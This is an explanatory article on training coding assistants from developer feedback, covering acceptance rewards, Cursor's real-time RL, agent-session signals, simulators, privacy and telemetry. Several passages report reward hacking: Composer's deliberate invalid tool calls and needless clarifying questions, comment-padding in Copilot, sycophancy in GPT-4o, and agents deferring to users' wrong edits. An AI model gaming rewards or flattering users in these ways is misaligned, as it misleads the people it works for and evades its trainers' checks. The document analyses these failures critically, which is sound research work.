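The average reward is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, so the model should show it. One with a 10% chance earns −0.15, so the model should show nothing. The model never has to state its estimate of p, because the reward alone trains it towards the right choice.

The same method works for any threshold t. The trainer sets the reward to 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection, and the expected value becomes

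(1 − t)p − t(1 − p) = p − t

Copilot once used a separate filter that apparently hid suggestions with less than a 15% chance of acceptance. Rewards of 0.85 for an acceptance and −0.15 for a rejection would set the same threshold. In general, if the rewards are a and −b, the threshold is b / (a + b). The rewards can therefore be measured in seconds saved. In the earlier example, an accepted suggestion saves 20 − 5 − 3 = 12 seconds and a rejected one wastes 3, so the threshold is 3 / 15, or 20%, as before.

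The simple reward ignores length, which is a flaw when the model can choose how much to write. A one-line suggestion with a 60% chance of being accepted has an average reward of 0.35, while a five-line suggestion with a 40% chance averages only 0.15, though it might save more typing. If the trainer multiplies the reward by the number of lines, the longer suggestion's average rises to 0.75 and exceeds the shorter one's. The reward Cursor used accounts for size and for the chance to jump elsewhere in the file and make further suggestions.

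### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor used a policy gradient, as Composer 2's training did, but took the reward from developers' reactions. Each update follows the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest:

gradient of expected reward = average of [reward × gradient of log π(suggestion | code)]

The formula requires an average over suggestions from the current model, π. After one update, the logged suggestions come from a slightly different model, so the formula no longer holds exactly. A trainer can correct for this by weighting each old suggestion by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. But this weight is a product of the ratios for each token. If each of 30 tokens has become 10% more likely, the weight is 1.1³⁰, or about 17, and a few suggestions can dominate the update. Weighting also can't show how users would have reacted to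 suggestions the old model never made.

A coding agent can retry a training task at any time, but only a real developer can accept or reject a completion, so Cursor released new versions of the model to its users throughout the day. Releasing a version and collecting the reactions took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so even a 1.5-hour cycle covered about 25 million.

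The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so developers accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer unwanted ones. This is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the model writes better code. If the predecessor had withheld 21% of its suggestions, all of which developers would have rejected, and left the rest unchanged, its acceptance rate would have risen by 27%.

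### Training on edits instead of key presses

Augment, which also makes coding tools, used a less direct method. *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (Dong, 2024) describes how the company recorded the state of the repository and the sequence of text changes as developers worked. Augment trained a reward model on these records and then optimised the completion model against it. Because nobody had to compare two answers, the reward model could learn from 100 times as much data. The data came from Augment's own developers and from open-source users who had opted in.

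Edits contain more information than a press of Tab, since they show what the developer wrote instead of a rejected suggestion. But Dong doesn't explain how the reward model turns edits into a score, so the method is hard to copy or judge. The size of the gain is also unclear, because the text compares it to the gain from doubling the model's size or using ten times as much fine-tuning data, while the chart's caption gives the data figure as twice as much. Both comparisons rest on Augment's internal benchmark.

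GitHub's *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* shows how much a next-edit model depends on the kind of editing data it is trained on. Such a model suggests changes to existing lines as well as new text at the cursor. GitHub first trained one on internal pull requests, and it did worse than an ordinary language model. It tended not to edit unfinished code and often suggested nothing. A pull request records only the finished change, not the order of the edits or the moments when it was best to suggest nothing. GitHub then recorded volunteers as they edited code, which captured both. A small, carefully selected set of these recordings worked better than a larger one.

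After SFT on those recordings, GitHub used reinforcement learning with a large reasoning model as the judge, so the model could also learn from code for which nobody had recorded the right next edit. Three releases followed in one year. In April, the editor showed 17.9% more suggestions and the acceptance rate rose by 10.0%, so developers accepted about 30% more suggestions in total. In May, the editor showed 18.8% fewer suggestions and the acceptance rate rose by 23.2%, so the total accepted was unchanged. In November, it showed 24.5% fewer and the rate rose by 26.5%, so the total fell by about 4%. The April release is the best evidence that the suggestions improved, although the acceptance rate rose more in the later releases.

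The latest Copilot model, from November 2026, still learns from a judge's verdicts rather than directly from acceptances. To correct the judge, the Microsoft team collected equal numbers of cases in which developers had accepted a suggestion, rejected one, or received none. Over 24 rounds, an agent compared the judge's verdicts with these outcomes and rewrote the judge's instructions. This reduced the judge's wrong rejections by 8.4% and its wrong approvals by 1.1%.

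A corrected judge can score suggestions that no developer has seen, so the trainer doesn't have to release every version of the model to get feedback. The judge can also apply standards that developers seldom have time for while typing. But the policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, whereas Cursor's reward came from developers.

### Suggestions that nobody saw

Acceptance logs cover only the suggestions that the editor showed, and the editor tends to show those with a good chance. Take 1,000 moments when a suggestion is ready, half of them in routine code and half in unusual code:

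| Context | Moments | Chance of being shown | Shown | True acceptance rate | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine code | 500 | 90% | 450 | 40% | 180 |
| Unusual code | 500 | 10% | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Both | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 25% | 185 |

The raw logs give an acceptance rate of 185 / 500, or 37%. If the editor had shown everything, developers would have accepted 200 suggestions in routine code and 50 in unusual code, which is 25%. A team that removed the filter expecting a 37% acceptance rate would therefore get 25%. Comparing the raw rates of two models with different filters is just as misleading, since the model with the stricter filter looks better even if both write the same code.

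Inverse-probability weighting corrects the error by dividing each acceptance by the chance that the editor would show that suggestion. An acceptance in routine code counts as 1 / 0.9, and one in unusual code counts as 1 / 0.1:

(180 / 0.9 + 5 / 0.1) / 1,000 = (200 + 50) / 1,000 = 25%

Each of the five acceptances in unusual code now counts as ten, so the result is sensitive to chance. With only 50 suggestions, two more or two fewer acceptances would be quite normal, and would move the overall estimate by two percentage points.

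The method also requires the editor to choose suggestions at random within each context, with a known probability. If it picked the 50 most promising of 500 suggestions in unusual code, their acceptance rate would be a poor guide to the other 450, and dividing by 0.1 would overestimate the total. A filter with a strict cut-off is worse because it never shows some suggestions, and weighting can't make up for the missing reactions.

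JetBrains dealt with this by switching off its existing control models while it collected training data for the filter. This made completion noticeably worse for users, so the training set had to stay small. A less disruptive option is to show each suggestion the filter would hide with a small probability, say 2%, and record that probability. Most users would hardly notice, and the team would keep collecting data on suggestions that the filter normally hides.

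Online training like Cursor's has a similar problem. If the model stops making suggestions in unusual code, it receives a reward of 0 there every time. It may later become good enough to help, but its rewards won't reflect this unless it occasionally makes a suggestion there.

The people in the logs are a selected group too. Mozannar and colleagues studied Microsoft staff, and Bibaev and colleagues studied volunteers who had installed a test version of the editor. Heavy users also produce far more events than others. The Microsoft team limits their influence by averaging over people rather than suggestions, and by capping each person's retained characters at 35,000.

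### Does acceptance measure quality?

Developers can accept more or fewer suggestions even when the model stays the same. In one of the Microsoft team's A/B tests, acceptances fell by 10.2% when the editor waited for the whole suggestion instead of showing the first part as soon as it arrived. When the draft text used to speed up generation was less effective, suggestions appeared 11.4% later and acceptances fell by 7.9%. Explicit dismissals fell by 22.4% when the editor stopped bringing back suggestions that the developer had ignored.

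Acceptance also depends on the person. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company. The paper's small neural network correctly predicted 92.2% of reactions on a balanced set of acceptances and rejections. Two of its most important inputs were the editor version and the share of earlier suggestions the developer had accepted, neither of which describes the suggested code. The published figures imply that a 32-billion-parameter coding model, asked directly for a prediction, was right about 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

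Whether a developer accepts a suggestion also depends on what they are doing at the time. In an earlier study, Mozannar and colleagues asked 21 programmers to label what they were doing at each moment, such as thinking about their code or checking a suggestion. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of acceptance predictions from 61.9% to 83.6%. Ordinary logs don't contain these labels, so a model trained on the logs may treat a suggestion rejected for bad timing as bad code.

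Maximising acceptance also favours short suggestions, because the first line of an answer is more likely to be right than the whole of it. Mozannar and colleagues took correct solutions to HumanEval's 164 problems, cut each off at every possible point, and used an acceptance model to select the best length. When the prompt already contained some of the solution, the model selected no more than the first fifth of the remaining code for over 60 problems, and a single token for at least 40.

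According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised Copilot for acceptance, but found that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. So it added accepted and retained characters as a target. An early version trained with reinforcement learning then padded its completions with comments, and GitHub had to penalise unnecessary ones.

A better test of acceptance is whether it accompanies faster work. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people, mostly students, 35 minutes to solve short programming tasks with or without an AI model. The table shows the three models tested as autocomplete. The times combine people who used each model for autocomplete with people who used it for chat. People without a model took 400 seconds per task.

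| Model | Suggestions accepted | Change in time per task |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | +10 seconds |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | −64 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | −78 seconds |

People accepted the fewest suggestions from CodeLlama-34b, yet it seems to have saved them about a minute per task. This evidence is only suggestive, because neither the time saving nor the difference in acceptance rates (5% versus 9%) was statistically significant. Task times matched how often people left accepted code unchanged better than they matched acceptance rates. Accepted code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b was more likely than code from CodeLlama-7b to remain unchanged over the next minute. The models are old, but the mismatch between acceptance and time saved does not seem specific to them.

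When a developer sees two suggestions at once, timing and mood have less influence on which one they accept. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*, built an editor extension that showed pairs of suggestions from ten models. It waited until both suggestions were ready, showed them in random order and counted the accepted one as the winner. In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes.

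The resulting ranking barely correlated with three standard coding benchmarks (−0.15 to 0.10). It correlated more strongly (0.62) with the coding votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chat answers. With ten models at most, these correlations are very imprecise. Chi and colleagues suggest that the ranking differs from the benchmarks because the tasks differ, since only 18% of their users' work resembled the algorithm puzzles that many benchmarks contain. The votes therefore add information that benchmarks lack, though not necessarily about maintainability. The median voter decided in seven seconds, and the extension served about 390 suggestions for every vote.

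In the newest comparison, the Microsoft team replaced its previous pair of models with its 2026 model without changing the editor. Developers accepted about as many suggestions as before, but the number of accepted characters that remained after 30 seconds fell by 13.3%, which the team would have missed if it had looked only at acceptances. After the team also adapted the editor, the fall shrank to 3.3% and was no longer statistically significant.

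Retained characters are a better measure of how much a suggestion helped, but longer suggestions also score higher on it. If the shop's developer accepts the 60-line patch piece by piece and keeps it, the editor records about five times as many retained lines as for the 12-line patch. A team using this measure to choose between two models would pick the one that copies the helper.

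## Learning from coding-agent sessions

An inline suggestion is a few lines of code, and a developer judges it in seconds. A coding agent may read twenty files, run the tests and edit three modules before the developer sees any result, and it can take weeks to find out whether the work was good.

For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. The sessions contain about 229,000 user messages and 2 million tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command, or roughly nine calls per message. A single judgement after many calls therefore gives little information about which actions helped, like a single reward at the end of a long training run. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) notes that even a successful patch may follow several irrelevant actions.

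Many messages don't ask for code. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, examined 4,782 sessions in JetBrains' editors. About half had only one user message, and a third had at least three. In those longer sessions, bug fixes and new features made up 45% of the messages. In the other messages, developers mostly asked the agent to explain code, plan, review or run something, and they often switched between these during a session. A reward based only on edits leaves out most of this work.

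### Four signals and what they miss

Trainers can look for a developer's verdict in four places:

| Signal | What it records | Bad code it can miss | Good code it can count against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit persistence | Whether the agent's code is still in the codebase some time later | Code with a fault that nobody notices | Code that developers delete because plans changed |
| Dissatisfied follow-up | A message that corrects the agent, reports a failure or repeats the request | Code that the user fixes by hand or puts up with | Correct work that the user misjudges |
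| Revert | The user undoing the agent's change | A partly wrong change that the user repairs | A sound change that the user undoes to try another design |
| Explicit rating | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Code in sessions that nobody rates | Good code that comes with unwelcome advice |

Persistence depends on what developers notice, though it seems the most objective of the four. Suppose 20% of an agent's edits contain a fault such as the shop's copied helper. Developers notice and remove a quarter of the faulty edits, and 10% of the remaining edits disappear for unrelated reasons. The share of edits that persist is then 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75), or 85.5%. That share rises to 90% if training removes the fault completely, but also if training only makes the fault impossible to notice, so a better model and a more deceptive one get the same reward.

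Real sessions give some reason to doubt that survival into a commit is a reliable sign of code quality. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of agent-written code survived into a commit. The figure was 65.0% in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, and 55.9% in sessions where the developer and the agent both contributed. But the vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.15 for the shared work and 0.12 for code that people wrote alone.

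The code that survived more often was therefore less secure, at least by the static analyser's count of weaknesses. Baumann and colleagues say the higher survival rate may reflect better-targeted code or less scrutiny. The kinds of project may also differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that careless reviewing let the weaknesses through. The comparison is still a good reason not to treat survival as a measure of security.

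Follow-up messages arrive sooner and are more specific, but they need interpretation. Some are explicit, such as "No, revert it", while others only imply a judgement. A developer who describes the same bug again in different words has probably rejected the first fix, and one who moves on to another feature has probably accepted it. Developers rarely praise an agent that has done what they asked. In *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a model judge labelled 535,737 rounds from senior engineers' sessions, where a round is one user message and the agent's full response. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive.

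Baumann and colleagues also used a model judge, but found that users pushed back after about 46% of messages. The two groups of developers differ, and the Qwen Team told its judge to choose neutral whenever the signal was ambiguous. A dissatisfaction rate is therefore useful for comparing two models under the same judge, but means little on its own.

### Training on what users write back

The Qwen Team used the labels directly instead of training a reward model on these reactions. It argues that users' wishes are too varied for a fixed reward model to capture, and that a stronger policy would exploit its errors. Using the labels still relies on a model's interpretation, but the model interprets a message that a real person wrote about the agent's actual work, so less has to be inferred.

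Ordinary SFT on the sessions would teach the model to imitate the bad rounds as well as the good ones. Giving the bad rounds less weight didn't reliably improve results. With full weight on every round, the model averaged 41.8% on three versions of SWE-bench. Dropping the bad rounds lowered the average to 37.2%, weighting them at 0.5 lowered it to 35.1%, and weighting them at 0.8 raised it to 44.4%. Some of this variation may be noise, but a round that annoyed the user can still contain a lot of competent work.

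The method that worked best, Span-KTO, applies KTO to one round at a time. For each round, it takes the same log-ratio that DPO uses, r, and compares it with z, a running average over recent rounds:

- loss for a positive round = −λ × sigmoid(β(r − z))
- loss for a negative round = −λ × sigmoid(−β(r − z))

Here β sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference, and λ sets the weight of each kind of round. Training makes positive rounds more likely and negative ones less likely, and the model learns from neutral rounds through ordinary SFT.

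Span-KTO scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 28.1% on an internal benchmark, compared with 54.2% and 14.8% for SFT. The Qwen Team reports each method's best checkpoint, so the scores are probably slightly too high. The benchmarks also measure whether agents complete tasks and follow instructions, not whether their code is easy to maintain. Of the complaints in the sessions, 77.7% concerned errors in execution or misunderstood requests, so the model probably learned mainly to avoid those.

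### Cursor's five-hour loop

The Qwen Team trained on recorded sessions. Cursor went further with its Composer models and repeatedly updated a model that customers were using. Composer 2's main training took place in simulated environments, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person directing the agent. Real sessions need no simulated person. Each cycle has five steps:

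1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of the model.
2. It converts users' responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. It runs the new version on its test suites, including CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts collecting again.

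The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data almost fully on-policy, as with Cursor Tab. Older data would increase the risk of training a behaviour past the point where it helps. Each update needs a large batch of user reactions because they are noisy.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test among users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model:

| Measure | Change |
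|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Cursor measured these changes in its own product and did not report sample sizes, margins of error or the original rates. If the changes are relative and, for example, 80% of edits persisted before, about 81.8% persisted afterwards.

The faster responses also make the other two results harder to interpret. In the Microsoft team's tests of Copilot, developers accepted fewer suggestions when the same kind of code took longer to appear. Composer's users may have complained less partly because they waited less. The two measures of satisfaction resemble the reactions that Cursor trains on, so they can't reveal faults that users overlook. The results suggest the loop made users slightly happier but are weak evidence that the code became more maintainable.

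### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer learned at least two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. The first was to make an invalid tool call on purpose when it was likely to fail at the task. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, so these examples never earned a negative reward.

A plausible explanation is that training kept lowering the probability of genuine attempts at hard tasks, because those attempts often failed. Some of that probability would have shifted to broken calls, which training never penalised. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples, but it doesn't say how it noticed the problem.

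The model's other trick, mentioned above, was to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits that might be penalised. Nothing in the reward reversed this incentive, so the editing rate would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised, but it hasn't published the new formula.

Avoiding risky edits can even make persistence look better. Suppose an agent receives 100 requests and makes 60 easy edits, 90% of which persist, and 40 risky ones, 60% of which persist. Overall persistence is (54 + 24) / 100, or 78%. If the agent asks questions instead of making 20 of the risky edits, persistence rises to (54 + 12) / 80, or 82.5%, although no edit is better and users get 20 fewer. Persistence should therefore be reported with the number of edits, which Cursor's A/B results don't include.

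Cursor Tab's reward is zero when it shows no suggestion, which makes sense because the developer can carry on typing. But a developer who has asked an agent for a fix loses time if the agent replies with a needless question.

Agents may already ask too few questions, though, so a fixed penalty for asking would be a poor solution. In SWE-chat, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or pushed back in half of them. Scoring each question by what follows would be better. A question was probably worth asking if the answer changes the agent's plan and the resulting edit persists, and probably not if the user replies "just do what I said".

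### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues admit that live training gives a model more to exploit, including faults in how the company collects data and turns it into rewards. But they argue that cheating is more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object, which alerts the company to the fault the model exploited.

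This is convincing for failures that users can see. If an agent makes a broken tool call or refuses to edit anything, the shop's export keeps crashing, and the developer will soon complain or switch to another tool. Real users also bring new problems every day, unlike a fixed set of tests.

The two reported cases support the argument less well, because Composer learned both tricks while training on users' reactions, and those reactions didn't correct either behaviour through the reward. The editing rate, which was measured separately, revealed the problem with clarifying questions, and engineers had to change the reward. Live use can expose cheating, but only if someone monitors more than the reward.

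Jackson and colleagues also say that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but the reward may not capture what users want. The argument is weakest for maintainability, because Composer's users typically respond within an hour, while a copied helper may cause no trouble for months, and a developer who is happy with the 60-line patch sends no bug report.

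Cursor expects agents to work for hours before the user returns, which will make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a complete result. This may help users notice half-finished or misdirected work, but hidden duplication could be harder to spot because they will have far more code to review at once.

### When approval becomes the reward

The best-documented case of user approval misleading a developer involves a chat model. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

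According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably contributed to the problem, but OpenAI didn't show that they would have caused it alone.

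The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the evaluation and A/B results over the testers. An A/B test that measures approval can't show that a model has become too good at winning approval. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the A/B results are good. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and will give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

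A coding agent can be sycophantic by deferring to a user's mistaken edits. *SWE-Touch* (2026) tests what agents do when a user edits the code during a task in a way that conflicts with the correct solution. For MiniMax M2.7, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, more than 70% of failures on tasks the same agent had solved without the interference involved leaving the conflict in the code. The benchmark doesn't show whether training on approval caused this, but such training could easily make it worse, since many users dislike having their edits undone.

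The shop's developer might wrongly insist that the checkout helper can't read "1.299,50" and tell the agent to write a new parser. A good agent would run the helper and report that it reads the number correctly. An agent trained on ratings might write the 60 lines and get a thumbs-up. A trainer can test for this by putting false claims into the user's messages and counting how often the agent checks them. The Qwen Team's judge also records whether each complaint was fair, which would let a trainer discard cases where the user was wrong.

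### Replaying a session with another agent

A company can't show every experimental model to its customers, so it would be useful to test new models on recorded sessions. But the user's recorded replies fit only what the original agent did. If a developer wrote "don't commit before the tests pass" because the original agent had committed too early, the message makes no sense to a new agent that hasn't committed anything.

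In November, *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) addressed this by turning each recording into a list of the user's goals, with the criteria for meeting each goal and the conditions that led the user to raise or drop it. After every turn by the new agent, a language model checks the criteria and conditions, updates the list and writes the user's next message. The simulated user then objects to an early commit only if the new agent makes one.

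The score rewards agents that need less guidance:

score = share of goals met × (messages from the real user + 1) / (messages from the simulated user + 1)

Both counts leave out the opening request. If an agent meets 80% of the goals after 7 simulated messages, and the real user sent 5, it scores 0.8 × 6 / 8, or 60%.

Kim and colleagues tested the simulator on 89 sessions. A model judge rated how similar its replies were to the real users' replies, on a scale from 0 to 100. It averaged 53.2, compared with 51.3 for SWE-Together, an earlier simulator that follows a script of the user's messages. The more important test compared two versions of the same agent, one instructed to repeat actions that the user had objected to and one instructed to avoid them. With the new simulator, the version instructed to avoid them won 66.3% of the comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. With the three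 earlier simulators, it won between 50.6% and 55.6%, which wasn't significantly better than chance.

The simulated users still make many mistakes. In 52.2% of the replays, they asked for work that the real user had never requested. Sixteen developers who reviewed replays of their own sessions said that 49% of the simulated messages sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not. Fourteen of the developers changed their ranking of the agents after reading the replays, often because a smaller, cheaper model had done well enough.

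Kim and colleagues also used the simulator to compare five models on 58 tasks. Which model was best depended partly on how users worked. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 81.6 and GPT-6 Sol third with 77.2, but GPT-6 Sol led when the opening request was detailed.

The method is seriously limited for judging maintainability because it counts anything the recorded user didn't object to as accepted. The simulated user also ignores new faults of a kind that never came up in the recording. If the shop's developer never noticed the copied helper, the simulated developer won't notice it either. A model trained against these simulators could also learn to exploit their fixed set of errors. Kim and colleagues used theirs only for evaluation, which is safer.

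### Adapting an agent to one developer

Past sessions might also let an agent learn one developer's habits, such as a preference for small changes. Huang, Du and Lan (2026), in *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, tested this in August with 206 SWE-chat sessions from 13 developers. They used 80% of each developer's sessions to write a "skill", a file of instructions added to the agent's prompt, and kept the rest for testing. They did not change the model's weights. Each rule in a skill needed support from at least two sessions, so that a single complaint wouldn't become a permanent instruction.

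An agent then repeated the test sessions with a simulated developer, and a model judge scored the results out of 100:

| Instructions given to the agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.27 |
| The developer's own skill | 67.64 |
| Another developer's skill | 67.75 |
| One generic skill from all the developers' sessions | 68.38 |

Only the generic skill was significantly better than no skill. It did just as well (68.37) when Huang, Du and Lan left out the sessions of the developer it was meant to help, so its value came from general advice rather than personal preferences. The simulated developer's complaint rate rose from 24.8% without a skill to 31.0% with the personal skill and 30.0% with the generic one.

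The personal skills were mostly accurate. Two human annotators found at least weak support in the sessions for about 87% of the skills' claims. The problem seems to be that an accurate description of a developer isn't necessarily useful for the next task. When the developer had at least six related earlier sessions, the personal skill beat no skill by 10.2 points and the generic one by 5.7. But this result is tentative, because it comes from 12 tasks in a single random split of the data.

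*TellOnce* (2026) found similarly modest gains from saving users' corrections and reusing them later. After the models learned from 60 tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna's first-attempt score on new tasks rose from 36.4 to 38.2, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 37.0 to 38.6. A simulated user again gave the feedback.

A team with limited data should probably start with advice that helps everybody, such as searching for an existing function before writing a new one. Personal instructions make more sense for someone who often does the same kind of work in the same codebase.

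### Consent and privacy

Learning from coding-agent sessions requires access to people's work. A session can reveal more than a completion log because it may contain private code, passwords and plans. It may also include customers' data if a developer pastes in runtime telemetry, such as an error log. The main companies have different rules for training on sessions, and the rules often depend on the type of account.

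**Cursor**'s permission to train on user data depends on a setting called Privacy Mode. When it is off, Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allows the company to store and train on codebase data, prompts, editor actions and code snippets. When it is on, neither Cursor nor the model providers may train on the user's code, although providers may keep conversations that trigger their abuse detectors. Cursor's *Privacy and data* adds that the setting is on by default for teams and administrators can stop members from turning it off.

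Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has used data from individual Copilot accounts (Free, Pro and Pro+) for training unless the user opts out. The data it may collect includes prompts, accepted or modified output, code around the cursor, file names, navigation patterns and ratings. GitHub doesn't train on the stored contents of private repositories, but it may use private code that Copilot processes while the developer is working. The programme excludes Business and Enterprise customers and repositories that enterprises own.

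**Anthropic** trains on sessions from Free, Pro and Max accounts, including Claude Code sessions, if the user's training setting is on. Even if the setting is off, Anthropic may use conversations it flags for safety review to train the models that enforce its usage policy, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* According to Anthropic's *Data policies*, it doesn't train generative models on Claude Code sessions under commercial terms unless the customer volunteers them.

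Augment Code says in *4 Essential data questions for your AI coding platform* that it has never trained on a customer's software without explicit permission, and that training on proprietary code is off by default. This is a sales document, so customers should also check what their plan's contract counts as permission.

These rules also affect what a model can learn. Business customers are mostly absent from the data unless they volunteer, and they include many of the teams with large private codebases and formal reviews. A model trained on the remaining sessions may learn more from people working alone, who have less reason to care whether a colleague can maintain the code. A trainer can check for this by comparing the model's results on business and individual projects, using sessions that companies have agreed to share.

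Consent is also hard to withdraw completely. JetBrains' *Product data collection FAQ* says that the company will provide a way to remove data on request, but that it may keep using a model already trained on the data.

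## Grounding suggestions in data from running software

Coding sessions show what developers thought of the code, but not what happened once customers used it. Source code and tests also don't show which functions run most often, what inputs arrive, which errors recur and where people give up. In the online shop, a profile might show that the export feature uses almost no processor time, while the checkout reads prices thousands of times a minute. Error reports might contain a second price format that crashes the export. Recordings of customers' visits might show people pressing the export button three times because nothing seems to happen.

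Grafana's *Telemetry-driven development* (2026) argues that an agent with data from running software can plan for realistic traffic and won't waste effort optimising code that rarely runs. Hud's *The Missing Context* adds that the code in an editor may differ from the code in production because build tools transform it. Both arguments are sensible, but Grafana and Hud, like many other advocates, sell telemetry products. Neither post measures whether agents write better code with the data.

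Runtime telemetry has three possible uses, with different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Use | Example in the shop | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Context for a suggestion | The agent reads the export's error log before writing a patch | Controlled experiments, mostly with data from test runs or past bug reports |
| Score for candidate changes | Several price parsers compete on a sample of real prices | Large savings measured at two companies, without a comparison group |
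| Label for training | A change that caused an outage becomes a negative example | Models that predict risky changes, not models that write safer ones |

### Logs and traces as context

One of the CursorBench tasks in *Composer 2 Technical Report* is hard to solve from the source code alone. A developer reports that a scoring job succeeded on its second and third attempts but still ended with an error message that all three had failed. The developer points the agent to the code and the production logs, which contain unrelated warnings from the production service.

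The real cause is a bug in esbuild, which translates newer JavaScript and TypeScript into code that older systems can run. The translated code stored the first attempt's error in a variable and didn't clear it before the next attempt, so the old error came back even when a later attempt succeeded. To find the bug, the agent has to combine the logs with knowledge of the build tool and ignore the most obvious warnings. The task illustrates why logs matter, but Cursor doesn't report how often agents solve it with and without them.

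*DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 60 past bugs from distributed systems, which are programs that run across several machines. Each model tried to fix each bug twice, once with just the repository and a description of the symptom, and once with an additional short bundle of material that could include logs, stack traces, runtime state and notes on the code.

On the 31 hardest bugs, the extra material raised the average success rate from 31.0% to 50.0%. It turned 72 failures into successes and 13 successes into failures. GLM 4.7 improved most, from 9.7% to 48.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 51.6% to 64.5%, which wasn't statistically significant, but it used 61% fewer tokens. Current models are stronger than either, so they may gain more in speed than in success rate.

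These results don't show how much of the improvement came from runtime data, because Yan and colleagues didn't test the logs without the notes. One of the published notes explains which value a recovery function passes to a series of operations, and that is already close to a diagnosis.

Accurate data can also mislead an agent. In one case, a failing test reported that disk use had grown past 512 MB. The fault was a thread stuck while sending data over the network. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that the database's log files also had a default limit of 512 MB, and spent 45 of its 205 steps reading the storage code.

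Such distance between symptom and fault is common in distributed systems. For *DistDebug-Bench*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 120 real failures, and 75 of the reports had no usable stack trace from the project's own code. In the other 45, the crash was in the same place as the fix only 13 times (about one in nine of all the reports) and in a different component 26 times.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TeleGen*, tested logs on a simpler problem, repairing web applications that a model had just written. A browser agent tried to complete tasks in each application, such as submitting a form, and a repair agent then had one chance to fix the failures. All the repairs started from the same applications:

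| Information given to the repair agent | Tasks passed, out of 647 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 399 | 61.7% |
| Task results | 438 | 67.7% |
| Task results and raw logs | 484 | 74.8% |
| Task results and a summary of the logs | 493 | 76.2% |

The logs help because faults that need different fixes can look the same on screen. If a form doesn't respond, the click may never have reached the code, the server may have refused the request, or the page may have ignored a correct reply. Most of the improvement came from having the logs, since summarising them added only nine solved tasks. Repair with summaries solved 106 tasks that ordinary repair did not, but failed 51 that ordinary repair solved.

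One of the repairs raises a doubt about these scores, because it may have helped only the browser agent that tested the software. The logs showed that a list of clients had loaded but that the browser agent never selected one. The repair agent replaced the standard drop-down menu with clickable cards, and the task then passed, but people may have had no trouble with the menu. The logs came from the same tasks that Luo and colleagues used for grading, not from customers. Repair with summaries also used about 47% more tokens than ordinary repair, and the extra tokens could have been used for another attempt.

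*On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) compared fresh attempts with trace-guided repair, allowing the same number of model calls for each. Four older Qwen2.5 models were given six more calls per task on programs they had failed to repair. Each model either made six fresh attempts or wrote one program and repaired it using a trace, which recorded the variables' values next to each line.

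| Benchmark | Unsolved tasks | Solved with fresh attempts | Solved with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 227 | 299 |
| HumanEval | 40 | 20 | 21 |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 29 | 22 |

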